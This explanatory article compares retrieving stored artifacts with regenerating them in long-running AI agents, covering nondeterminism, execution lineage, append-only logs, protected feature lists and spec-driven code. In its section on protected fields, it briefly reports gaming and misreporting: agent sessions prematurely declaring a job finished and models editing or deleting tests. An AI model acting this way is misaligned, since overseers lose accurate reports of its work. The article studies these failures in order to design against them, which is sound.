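# Regenerating versus retrieving canonical artifacts in long-running agents

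## What it means to regenerate or retrieve an earlier output

An AI agent that works on one task for days or weeks often needs something it settled earlier, such as a design, a rule, a fact or a promise. It can retrieve the version it stored, or regenerate it and risk a result that does not match the original. The problem has no agreed name. Researchers working on agent memory, coding agents, workflow software and ways to shorten long transcripts have each encountered part of it.

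Suppose an agent runs a booking service for rental equipment for a month. On day 1 it sets a 14-day refund window, decides that every customer ID will be two letters followed by six digits, designs the bookings database, and promises one customer that her equipment will arrive on day 26. On day 20 it needs all four of these again, because a refund request comes in, a partner company asks for the ID format, a new feature requires a change to the database, and the customer asks whether her date still holds.

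An *agent* here is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The *harness* is the software around the model. It assembles the text that the model reads at each step, runs the tools (to send an email or query a database, for example) and stores whatever must outlast the step. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, distinguishes the model from the harness because the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. It lists losing track of an earlier decision among the typical failures of agents on long tasks.

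The *context window* is the text that a model can read at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, gives its size as one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company's recent models and 200,000 for the others. A month of bookings, emails and tool output can overflow either. The harness may then use *compaction*, which replaces older parts of the context with a shorter version, usually a model-written summary. By day 20, the messages from day 1 may survive as one line of that summary, or not at all. A bigger window does not fully solve the problem, since, as Chen and colleagues point out, a system can have a very long context and still start every session with nothing from earlier ones.

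The refund window, the ID format, the database design and the promised date are all *artifacts*, outputs on which later work depends. To *retrieve* an artifact is to fetch the stored version and use it unchanged, as when the harness reads "refund window: 14 days" from a file and places that line in the context. To *regenerate* it is to have the model produce it again from the original sources, a summary or the model's weights (the numerical parameters learned in training). An agent that regenerates the refund rule on day 20 works out what a sensible window would be for such a business, and may arrive at 30 days instead of 14. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, draws the same contrast for program code: an agent that calls a stored routine avoids both regenerating it and the errors that regeneration introduces.

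### Why a second generation differs from the first

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, write the output $Y$ of one model call as

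$$Y \sim D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S)\big).$$

Here $S$ is the agent's state (its goal, conversation, memory, tools and surroundings), $P_\theta$ gives the model's token probabilities in that state, and $D_\lambda$ is the decoding procedure with its settings. If the state $R$ of the random number generator is also fixed, and the weights, context and numerical environment stay identical, then the output is a deterministic function of its inputs, $Y = D_\lambda(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S), R)$, and the run repeats exactly. A month-long run can break every one of these conditions.

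A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token, and at zero the decoder always takes the token with the highest score. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had given the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. This produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

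Rounding and server load can change a model's response to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the low-level routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. If two tokens are nearly tied for first place, a tiny rounding difference can reverse them, so a user's answer can change when other people send more requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a response.

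This source of variation can be removed, but doing so slows the model down. When Thinking Machines Lab substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test, the faster of its two deterministic versions took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software did in 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in another widely used serving system. Most users of a commercial model cannot make such changes, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still treats variation at temperature zero as a problem in November 2026. Some users cannot set the temperature either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting, and *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark,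 had to make an exception for reasoning models that do not accept a temperature of zero.

The difference between "Queens" and "New York City" is harmless, but in an agent, a one-token difference can change the next tool call and everything after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this on 60,000 runs of coding agents, which repeatedly tried to fix 500 real software bugs under identical settings. Runs on the same bug typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended in different solution strategies. Setting the temperature to zero did not prevent variation, as one agent's score on the 500 bugs still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs. Another agent, at its normal temperature, would solve 52.9% of the bugs at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% of them all five times. These were open models well short of today's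 strongest, and the best of the three was more consistent, with corresponding figures of 76.2% and 49.1%. However, the harnesses kept the whole transcript and never compacted it, which removed a source of variation that the booking agent would face.

That further source is the context. On day 20 the model reads nineteen days of complaints, bookings and summaries that did not exist on day 1. In Hydari and Iqbal's terms, $S$ has changed, so the new call does not repeat the original, and even a deterministic server would not reproduce the old answer.

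The model may also have changed, since an operator can move to a new version within a month. A prompt line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually worked on Claude Fable 5.1, but in Anthropic's own tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 from deliberating at medium effort or above. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that assumptions built into a harness can also go stale as models improve. It describes a harness whose engineers had added context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as its context window filled.

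### What an agent can find again and what only a record can settle

This variation does not always matter. Suppose that on day 1 the agent also looked up the fee its payment provider charges. On day 20 it can look up the fee again by a different route, word the answer differently, and check it against the provider's price list. For a fact like this, a correct new answer is as good as the stored one, and better if the provider has raised its fee since day 1.

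The refund window is different because the agent made 14 days the rule by adopting it, and customers then booked on those terms. No fact about hired equipment makes 14 days more correct than 21. If the agent judged the question afresh on day 20, it might have excellent reasons to prefer 21 days, but that would still be the wrong answer to a customer who asks what the window is. The promised date works the same way. The agent can use stock levels and courier times to estimate when the equipment could arrive, but not to work out which date it gave the customer. Promises and decisions meant to bind later action in this way are *commitments*, and a good argument for some other value does not change what the agent committed to.

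The ID format and the database design are intermediate cases. The agent can see the format in any existing customer ID and read the table structure from the live database. This is still retrieval, because the agent is reading traces that the earlier decisions left outside its notes. Those traces are incomplete, however. For example, the agent can tell from the database that the phone number field is allowed to be empty, but not whether the designer intended that or overlooked it.

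Guessing games give the clearest evidence of what happens to a choice that nobody wrote down. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tests models as hosts of Hangman, where the host picks a secret word and the player guesses letters. The paper first proves that a host which sees only the public conversation cannot both keep more than one word possible and answer faithfully to one fixed word. Suppose the history $H$ fits two words, $s$ and $s'$, and the player's next guess $x$ requires a different reply for each. The model draws its reply from $\pi(\cdot \mid H, x)$. Because this distribution does not depend on the secret, it is the same whichever word the model "picked", and it cannot give the right answer in both cases.

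They then stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation into several branches. They asked for the word in one branch and asked about rival candidates in the others. Plain models affirmed the word they had revealed, and no other, in 2% to 12% of games. Four memory systems built to search past conversation did no better (0% to 14%), because there was nothing in the conversation to find. When the harness made the model rewrite a short private note at every turn, the figure rose to between 76% and 100%. But on a second task, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness, one of the four models reached only 18% with the same kind of note.

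Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, found that a deployed assistant has nowhere to hold a choice it has not written down. All users share the weights, which do not change during use. The cache that speeds up generation contains only information computed from the tokens already in the context. Hidden reasoning can carry a choice forward only if the model wrote the choice there and the system keeps that reasoning between turns. They also played five games in which ChatGPT Voice was supposed to think of a five-digit number and score guesses at it. Each time, it announced that it had picked a number, and its answers contradicted one another by the seventh turn. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed 73685, ChatGPT scored it as two digits right. When asked for its number at the end, in four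 games it named one that conflicted with most of its answers, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten. Five games on one account is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect from their proof.

A simulation in the same paper is more directly relevant to the booking agent. Kocakir and Ugurdag modelled a host that has no fixed number but never contradicts itself. At each turn, it randomly picks a number compatible with its past answers and scores the guess against that number. Its games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same average as for a host with a real number, and in theory no player could use the outcomes to tell the two hosts apart. So consistency with everything on record is no evidence that a choice is the original one.

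Unlike the host in the games, the booking agent is allowed to record its choice of "14 days" in the open. But if it never does, or if compaction drops the line, it is in the same position as the Hangman host. Its context on day 20 fits a 14-day window and a 30-day window equally well, so its answer will have the same distribution whichever one it adopted on day 1. It may answer 14 again, because models asked to choose freely tend to favour the same few options, but the match would be luck. A wrong answer would read just as smoothly, and might go unnoticed until a customer produced the terms she had booked under.

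### Three views

There are three main views on how agents should handle earlier outputs. The first is that the harness should store one canonical copy of each artifact, which every later step should read. The second is that people and agents should maintain a written specification of what an output must do and regenerate the output from it when they need it. The third is that the agent should condense its own record as it works and decide for itself what to carry forward.

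## The case for one stored copy that agents read

Supporters of the first view want agents to treat earlier outputs much as a company treats its accounts. Staff read figures from one official set of books, and nobody changes an entry outside a set procedure. They think the harness should move anything that later work depends on out of the context window and into a durable artifact, such as a file or a database record. The model reads the artifact when it needs it, and can change it only through a step that the harness controls.

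On day 20, the booking agent would read "refund window: 14 days" from a terms file, even if it would now choose a different number. If the owner decided on 21 days for new customers, the agent would make the change through a tool that records the old and new values, the date and the owner's approval.

The harness also needs a reliable way to identify the official copy. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, point out that an ordinary agent loop mixes drafts, self-criticism, tool results and final answers in one transcript. A person reading the transcript can usually work out which draft counts, but the harness can't do so reliably. They propose that each step of a job publish one canonical output, and that later steps read only that output.

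### Execution lineage

Rosen and Rosen call their scheme *execution lineage*. It works like a software build system, which rebuilds only the parts of a program that a change affects.

They describe a job as a graph $G = (V, E)$. Each node $v$ is a step that produces an artifact, and each edge $(u, v)$ lets step $v$ read the artifact from step $u$. The graph has no cycles, so no step depends on its own output. A step may contain one model call, or several with checks in between. The model cannot add steps to the graph, and it receives only the inputs that the graph declares for its step.

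The harness gives each step an identity key:

$$k_v = h\big(\sigma_v,\; x_v,\; \{k_u : u \in \mathrm{pred}(v)\}\big)$$

Here $\sigma_v$ is the step's specification, $x_v$ is a fingerprint of the inputs it actually received, and the $k_u$ are the keys of the steps immediately before it. The function $h$ is a hash, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the data changes. Before running a step, the harness computes its key and looks for a stored result with the same key. If it finds one, it restores that artifact exactly. Otherwise it runs the step and stores the new result.

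Suppose the booking agent maintains a web page through four steps:

- Step C summarises the courier's price list.
- Step S turns the stock records into a catalogue.
- Step D sets delivery charges, using the summary from C.
- Step W writes the web page from the catalogue, the delivery charges and the terms file with the 14-day refund window.

The four keys are

$$k_C = h(\sigma_C, x_C), \qquad k_S = h(\sigma_S, x_S),$$
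$$k_D = h(\sigma_D, x_D, \{k_C\}), \qquad k_W = h(\sigma_W, x_W, \{k_S, k_D\}).$$

Now the courier raises its prices. This changes $x_C$, and therefore $k_C$. Since $k_C$ goes into $k_D$, and $k_D$ goes into $k_W$, those two keys change as well. Nothing in $k_S$ depends on the courier, so it stays the same. The harness reruns C, D and W, and takes the catalogue from storage. Other changes spread differently:

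| What changes | C: courier summary | S: catalogue | D: delivery charges | W: web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The courier raises its prices | rerun | reuse | rerun | rerun |
| A new generator arrives in stock | reuse | rerun | reuse | rerun |
| The owner rewrites the instructions for the page | reuse | reuse | reuse | rerun |
| A customer complains by email | reuse | reuse | reuse | reuse |

In the last case, no step takes complaints as an input, so no key changes and the page stays byte-for-byte identical. In an ordinary loop, the complaint would be in the model's context the next time it rewrote the page and might affect what it wrote.

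The harness gets repeatable results by reusing stored answers instead of calling the model again. The model itself is still nondeterministic, so when a price change makes step W run again, the model may reword the whole page. The keys can also cause unnecessary reruns, because the harness computes them only from each step's inputs. If the courier corrects a spelling mistake in its price list, step C may produce exactly the same summary as before, but $k_C$ will still change, so D and W will run again.

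The scheme also protects a decision only if the person who builds the graph enters it as an input. If a step computes the decision, the harness updates it like any other result. In the example, the refund window comes from a file. If a step had instead chosen the window based on recent repair costs, new cost figures would change that step's key, the harness would rerun the step as designed, and the model might pick 21 days.

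### Two experiments with a policy memo

Rosen and Rosen tested the scheme on a memo about whether a health system should expand its remote follow-up visits. They compared three set-ups, running each three times per task with GPT-5.2 at temperature 0.7. A plain loop received the previous memo, the current source documents and a normal request for an update. A better-informed loop also received a description of what had changed. The graph set-up received that description, the dependency graph, the stored artifacts and a plan, derived from the graph, of which steps to rerun.

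In one task, new material arrived about recruiting medical staff. The memo did not depend on it, so the right response was to leave the memo unchanged. In the other, an edit to the criteria for the recommendation required the expansion to be budget-neutral in its first year and to include controls on use. The right response was to update the implementation plan and the memo but leave the underlying evidence unchanged.

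| | Plain loop | Loop told what changed | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Irrelevant update** | | | |
| Runs that left the memo exactly as it was | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Runs that brought recruiting material into the memo | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Unnecessary change (0 is none) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Input tokens | 11,655 | 11,694 | 382 |
| Time | 33.5 s | 55.0 s | 7.9 s |
| **Edited criteria** | | | |
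| New constraint appears in the memo (1 is always) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memo agrees with the other documents (1 is fully) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Input tokens | 11,404 | 11,464 | 8,461 |
| Time | 38.7 s | 31.1 s | 73.6 s |

The irrelevant update is a better test of the loops than of the graph, because the graph already recorded that the memo did not depend on recruiting, which made its perfect score almost automatic. The loops rewrote the memo every time, even when given information about what had changed. However, both loops had been asked to update the memo, which invites a rewrite.

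After the edit to the criteria, all three set-ups produced memos that included the new constraint and got full marks for faithfulness, so the memos alone gave no reason to prefer the graph. The loops did worse because their memos no longer fully matched the criteria and plans behind them, and the next person to revise the work would inherit that mismatch. The graph also scored perfectly on preserving the earlier evidence and carrying the edit forward, but the loops have no scores on those measures. The graph was the slowest because it made two model calls in sequence.

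This evidence covers only two tasks in one subject area with one family of models, and both authors have an interest in the result because they work for ThruWire, a company in this business. They acknowledge that loops still produce competitive final prose when all the sources fit in the context, and that a loop with its own state tracking might close some of the gap. They also suspect that slightly inconsistent documents would drift further apart over many revisions, but each of their tests covered a single revision.

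### Logs that only grow

Many supporters of stored state prefer storage that never overwrites anything, such as an *append-only log*, where the harness only adds entries at the end. For example, the booking agent's log might have an entry from day 1 that sets the refund window to 14 days and another from day 12 that sets it to 21 days for new bookings. The harness finds the current rule by reading the entries in order. It can also find the rule that applied to a customer who booked on day 5, which would be missing from a file that stored only the latest value.

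Anthropic built its hosted agent service around such a log, as *Scaling Managed Agents* explains. Anthropic calls the log the session and stores it outside both the context window and the harness. The harness adds each event as it happens, and if the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event. The model can also read any part of the log, such as the events that led up to a particular action. Anthropic chose this design because compaction and trimming irreversibly discard text before anyone can know which parts later steps will need. With the log, an agent can recover a detail that a summary left out, but only if it checks the log.

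Brady (2026) goes further in *Springdrift*, using ten append-only stores for facts, tasks, emails and other records. The system rebuilds its current state by replaying them, so an operator can trace any fact to the cycle of work that created it. Brady ran one instance of the system for one operator over 23 days, and presents the result as an illustration, not as proof that the design works in general.

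Springdrift also shows that keeping every entry does not settle which entry should count. It reduces its confidence in a stored fact over time according to

$$c_t = c_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h},$$

where $c_0$ is the original confidence, $t$ is the fact's age and $h$ is a half-life, set to 30 days by default. When several facts share a name, a periodic clean-up keeps the one with the higher confidence. Under this formula, a refund rule that the agent recorded on day 1 with a confidence of 1 would be down to about 0.64 by day 20. That is reasonable for a courier's prices, which go out of date. It is the wrong treatment for a commitment, which binds just as firmly on day 20 as it did on day 1.

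### The repository as the system of record

A *version control* tool such as git keeps every saved version of a project, logs who changed what, and can restore any version. The folder it tracks is called a repository. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends git for tracking work across sessions. It also suggests that developers consider a fresh context window instead of compaction, and have the model start by reading its progress notes, list of tests and git history.

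*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that put everything it knew about a product into the repository. Over five months, three engineers (later seven) directed the coding agent Codex to write about a million lines of code, and wrote none by hand. The agents could not see decisions the engineers made in chat threads, shared documents or conversation. If the team agreed on a design in Slack, someone had to add it to the repository, or it would be as unavailable to the next agent as to a new employee.

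At first the team put all its guidance in one large instruction file. The file took up context that the agent needed for the task, and when the team marked everything in it as important, the agent could not tell what mattered most. Old rules piled up, and software could not easily check the file. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that lists where to find information, and moved the details into a structured folder of design documents, product specifications and plans. Plans for complex work include a log of decisions, and the team keeps both active and completed plans under version control.

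Automatic checks confirm that the documents are up to date, correctly structured and linked to one another. Another agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections. When a written rule proves too weak, the team writes a program that rejects code violating it.

A shared record can spread mistakes as well as good decisions. Lopopolo reports that Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the results until they wrote down a set of firm principles and had background agents look for violations. Lopopolo estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken, but no second team worked without these methods for comparison, and OpenAI sells Codex. Lopopolo adds that nobody yet knows how well the design of a codebase written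 entirely by agents will stay coherent over years.

Smaller projects use the same idea to keep their instructions consistent. Claude Code and Codex look for instructions in different files, so a project that uses both can end up with two sets of rules. ras-commander's *Multi-Harness Agent Contract* (2026) makes one set of files canonical. The Claude-specific files load that set and add only notes for Claude.

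### Fields that the agent may not change

A stored copy offers little protection if the agent can freely rewrite it. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025, when it had Claude Opus 4.5 build large web applications over many context windows. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reports that a later session would sometimes see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the whole job finished.

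Anthropic's solution was to have the first session write a list of everything the application had to do. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features. Each entry contained a description, steps for testing the feature and a "passes" field set to false. Later sessions worked through the list. Anthropic allowed them to change only the "passes" field and banned them from removing or editing the tests. It stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because it found the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text.

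A model can disobey these instructions. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two members of Anthropic's Applied AI team, acknowledge that the JSON format does not itself prevent destructive edits. A community course by walkinglabs recommends a stricter arrangement, in which the agent can only request a check and cannot mark a feature as passing. The harness then runs the test and changes the status if the feature passes.

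*Prompting best practices* also distinguishes guidance from enforcement. For agents that handle financial records, Anthropic supplies a block of prompt instructions meant to protect a canonical artifact. The figures in the documents on file must remain the main version, and Claude must put any requested change that those documents do not support in a separate, labelled what-if "that nothing else reads from". But Anthropic warns that the block "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and tells developers to have a person approve every call to a tool that can move money.

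For the booking agent, the enforced version would be a terms file that it can read but not write, plus a tool for requesting changes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conceptual design with a similar control over an agent's whole memory, where the system would check each change for consistency before storing it.

This kind of protection also makes a wrong entry harder to correct. If the agent notices that the terms file contradicts the terms customers accepted, it has to request a correction and wait for someone to act on it.

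### Moving data without retyping it

An agent can read the right file and still send the wrong text. Suppose a customer asks for the full rental terms, which run to 2,000 words. If the model reads the file and types the terms into an email, it regenerates every word and could change any of them. If it instead writes a line of code that inserts the file into the email, the text goes from the disk to the customer without passing through the model. Programmers call this *passing by reference*, because the model handles only the file's name.

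Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) recommends this approach for agents that use many outside services. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When an agent calls such tools directly, every intermediate result goes through the context window. In Anthropic's example, an agent copying the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from one service to another has to read the whole transcript and write it out again, which could add 50,000 tokens. Anthropic adds that models may make more copying mistakes when the documents are large or the data is complex. If the model writes a short program to make the transfer, it doesn't have to reproduce the transcript.

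mbgsec's *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a commentary on the post, is blunter, describing language models at scale as "lossy data manipulators" and ordinary code as great at copying. Anthropic's example measures cost and not accuracy, however, so it does not establish how often a model miscopies.

References also let a reviewer check an agent's claims against the original data. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes how the messaging company uses teams of agents to investigate security alerts. Specialist agents search the company's records and cite the identifier of the tool call that supports each finding. A reviewing agent can use the identifier to open the original query and its result. Across 170,000 findings, the reviewer rated about 26% as less than plausible, including 15% that had no evidence or misread it. The reviewer is also a model and can make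 mistakes, but it works from the data rather than from another agent's description of it.

Passing by reference works best when the agent has to move, combine or compare artifacts, and helps less when it has to explain them. If a customer asks whether the terms cover a cancelled wedding, for example, the model has to read the terms and write an answer in new words.

### Open-ended work

The obvious objection is that someone has to know how the work is structured before they can build a graph or a feature list for it. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, cites Anthropic's 2024 advice that developers can give known subtasks a predefined workflow, but that the agent may need to choose its own steps if each finding determines what to do next. Rosen and Rosen accept this limit and say that brainstorming, open-ended discovery and the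 early framing of a problem may still go better in an unconstrained loop.

Anthropic's later experience partly supports the objection. Prabaker and Wilson report that the first session could list hundreds of features and so commit later sessions to mistaken design decisions. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Anthropic therefore had a planning agent describe the product only in broad terms, so that an early technical error would not spread into everything built on it. Just before work on each part began, a building agent and a testing agent agreed in writing on what would count as finished.

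Anthropic also gives an example of good work that would not have happened if the harness had treated the first design as canonical. One agent built a website for a Dutch art museum, and another criticised each version. After nine rounds, they had a polished, dark-themed landing page, much as the engineer had expected. In the tenth, the building agent abandoned that design and made a three-dimensional gallery, with paintings on the walls and doorways between the rooms.

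Better models also need less of this structure. When Anthropic moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, it stopped dividing the work into fixed stages and let the agent build in one continuous session. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* advises developers to rely more on the model's judgement and less on fixed rules.

But according to Prabaker and Wilson, the simplified harness still kept its shared state in files on disk. They say such records are worth keeping even with stronger models because compaction produces lossy summaries that can drift. So the objection is a good reason not to fix the order of work in advance, but a much weaker reason not to store the results. A team can let an agent explore freely and still record each decision after the agent makes it.

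In Slack's investigations, a directing agent decides after each round what to ask next and whether to stop. It keeps a journal with separate entry types for decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions and hypotheses, and the journal tool can only add entries. Every agent receives the journal, but none receives the earlier message history. After each review, the reviewing agent writes a new timeline of events from the journal, the latest review and the previous timeline. The system therefore stores its decisions permanently but regenerates its account of what happened as new evidence arrives.

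Slack says it would not want to pass on the full history even with infinite context windows, because old messages could make agents slower to respond to new information. It gives no figures for a version that did, so the size of the benefit is unknown. More generally, Ge and colleagues found that research on building agents has plenty of controlled evaluations but much less evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation.

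## The case for regenerating outputs from a maintained specification

Slack's agents store their decisions permanently and rewrite the timeline after each round. Supporters of the second view would extend that arrangement to most of what an agent produces. They want people and agents to maintain a written specification for each output and tests that check the output against it. The specification and tests would be the canonical artifacts. Code, plans and search indexes would be disposable, and an agent could regenerate them when needed.

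This view also depends on a stored copy. On day 20 the booking agent might write new code for handling refunds, but it would still read "refund window: 14 days" from the specification, as it would from a terms file under the first view. The two sides disagree about which artifacts need to be stored and read back rather than regenerated.

Code doesn't show which parts of a program's behaviour anyone wanted, which is one argument for protecting the specification. Podjarny (2025) argues in *How Tessl's Products Pioneer Spec-Driven Development* that an agent with only the code can't tell which parts it must leave alone. Podjarny founded Tessl, which sells tools for spec-driven development. Grove (2025), an OpenAI researcher, objects in the conference talk *The New Code* to developers saving the generated code but throwing away their prompts, which contain the intent.

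The other argument is about cost. Chad Fowler, a programmer and author, develops it in a series of essays called The Phoenix Architecture. In *Regenerative Software*, Fowler argues that developers preserved code because it was expensive to write and dangerous to replace. Now that models write it cheaply, Fowler would treat an implementation as a cache, a temporary copy that a system can discard and rebuild.

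Supporters differ in how far they would take this. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes three levels. In *spec-first* work, developers write a specification before generating the code for a task, and may discard the specification afterward. In *spec-anchored* work, they keep the specification and update it as the feature changes. In *spec-as-source* work, people edit only the specification.

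Many tools don't reach the third level. GitHub promotes its Spec Kit by saying that "maintaining software means evolving specifications", but Böckeler found that the tool opened a new branch for every specification, which suggested that each was meant to last for a single change. Tessl's framework came closer, and marked its generated files with a warning not to edit them. But according to Tessl, Podjarny has described fully disposable code as a possible future state.

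### One regeneration cycle

In *The Phoenix Primitives* (2026), Fowler lists four things a team must keep to be able to delete a program and generate a working replacement: the specification, the tests, the program's boundary and its provenance. The boundary consists of the data formats and interfaces that other programs depend on. Provenance is a record of which specification produced which program, which tests it passed and what prompted the change.

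Suppose the booking agent has a program that prints each day's deliveries, and on day 20 the owner wants the list to include phone numbers. A full cycle would go like this:

1. The owner approves a new line in the specification, which requires a phone number for every delivery.
2. The agent adds a test for the phone number and keeps all the earlier tests.
3. The harness gives the model the specification and the boundary, including the customer ID format that a partner company uses. The model writes a new program without seeing the old one.
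4. The harness runs every test. If any fail, the model revises the program or starts again.
5. When all the tests pass, the harness puts the new program into use and records the versions of the specification and tests behind it.

The record in step 5 helps when something goes wrong later. In Fowler's example, an investigator learns that a faulty program came from version 2.3 of its specification but had passed only version 2.1 of the tests. Nobody had updated the tests to cover the new requirement.

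Acceptance in step 4 depends entirely on the tests. If $T$ is the set of tests, the harness will accept any program in

$$A = \{\,p : p \text{ passes every test in } T\,\}.$$

The new program is one member of $A$, and another run might have produced a different one. Users can count on a behaviour surviving regeneration only if every program in $A$ has it.

In *The Deletion Test*, Fowler suggests a way to find out whether a team is ready to regenerate its code from a specification. He asks developers to imagine deleting all their code and generating it again, then say how they would judge whether the result was correct. If they would compare it with the old code, the old code is still acting as the specification.

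### Two versions that pass the same tests

Suppose the specification for the booking business includes these three requirements:

- List every booking due for delivery on a given date.
- Give each new customer a unique ID of two letters followed by six digits.
- Reject an invalid date with an error.

The tests check that the right bookings appear, that the IDs fit the pattern and never repeat, and that an invalid date produces an error. Both versions below pass.

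| Left open | First version | Second version | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the list | By delivery time | By surname | A driver who loads the van in list order |
| How to choose an ID | Initials and a running number (MK000412) | Random letters and digits (QT583920) | A partner who uses the numbers to find the newest customers |
| Wording of the error | "Enter the date as YYYY-MM-DD" | "Invalid date" | A customer who doesn't know which format to use |

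The agent could prevent each of these problems by adding a requirement and a test. But somebody has to know that the driver relies on the order of the list, and the driver may never have mentioned it.

Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal specification, gives a smaller example in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*. A request for a tool that converts miles to kilometres leaves open whether to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. If the booking business charged for delivery by the kilometre, a 100-mile trip could count as 160, 161 or 160.9 km. Wayne considers a specification sufficient if the person who asked for it would be satisfied with any reasonable program that meets it.

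That standard is sensible for a program that a model writes once. Regeneration requires more, because the second version must also satisfy people who have built habits or other software around the first. *Spec-driven development doesn't work if you're too confused to write the spec* applies this point to field names and data formats. These choices are often arbitrary, but two agents that make them differently will build programs that can't exchange data.

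A specification can leave out much more than the wording of an error message. A speaker in a Thoughtworks discussion had seen a model add a database once and leave it out another time because the specification was too loose.

Böckeler saw smaller variations when she generated code several times from the same Tessl specification, even though it described only one file. Making the specification more precise made the results more repeatable. Her trial was informal, and she doesn't report how many versions she made or how much they differed. Bjarnason and colleagues ran more systematic repeated tests on identical software bugs, but they counted failed tests rather than how often two passing versions behave differently, which is what matters to the driver.

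### Disposable plans and fresh searches

Some developers treat an agent's plans as disposable too. The best-known example is Geoffrey Huntley's "Ralph Wiggum" loop, in which a short script gives a coding agent the same prompt over and over. In one common version, the prompt tells the agent to read the specifications and the code, pick the most important item from a plan file, complete it, run the tests and update the plan. If the plan conflicts with the specifications, the agent must change the plan.

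Because the plan never takes precedence, an operator can delete a faulty one and have the agent write another from the specifications and the current code. Each pass can also start with a fresh context window. Huntley's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop* discusses such loops as a way to avoid compaction and "context rot", the decline in a model's work as its context fills up.

Deleting a plan is safe only if the plan contains nothing the agent needs to remember. Suppose the booking agent's plan includes the note "owner rejected automatic refunds on day 9". Neither the code nor the specification mentions the rejection, so a new plan might well propose automatic refunds again. The agent would need to move that decision into the specification before anyone deleted the plan.

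Developers of coding agents face a similar choice about search. The harness can build an index of the code in advance, or the agent can search the files each time it needs something. An index is a derived artifact, so it goes stale when someone edits the code and the harness fails to update it. A fresh search reads the current files, but it may take several attempts, and a search for the word "refund" won't find a function named `reverse_charge`. A fresh search differs from regenerating the code because the agent repeats only the work of finding the files and retrieves them unchanged.

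### Rewriting Bun in Rust

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite most of Bun in Rust. Bun runs JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. According to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the port covered the 535,496 lines written in Zig, while about a fifth of Bun's code was in C++. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused a steady stream of leaks and crashes. The Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes.

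Up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 worked at the same time, and after 11 days the Rust version passed the entire test suite on all six platforms. The work would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Bun's tests did a lot to keep its behaviour the same. The developers had written them in TypeScript, so they could run the same tests on either version. On Linux the suite made about 1.39 million checks, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test to make the new version pass.

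But Claude also had the old code to work from. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation of 1,448 Zig files into Rust, with as few changes in behaviour as possible. Before the translation began, Sumner and Claude spent about three hours deciding which Rust patterns should replace which Zig patterns, and Claude wrote the decisions into a guide. A second document set out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. In a trial on three files, two reviewing agents compared each translation with the original and both documents.

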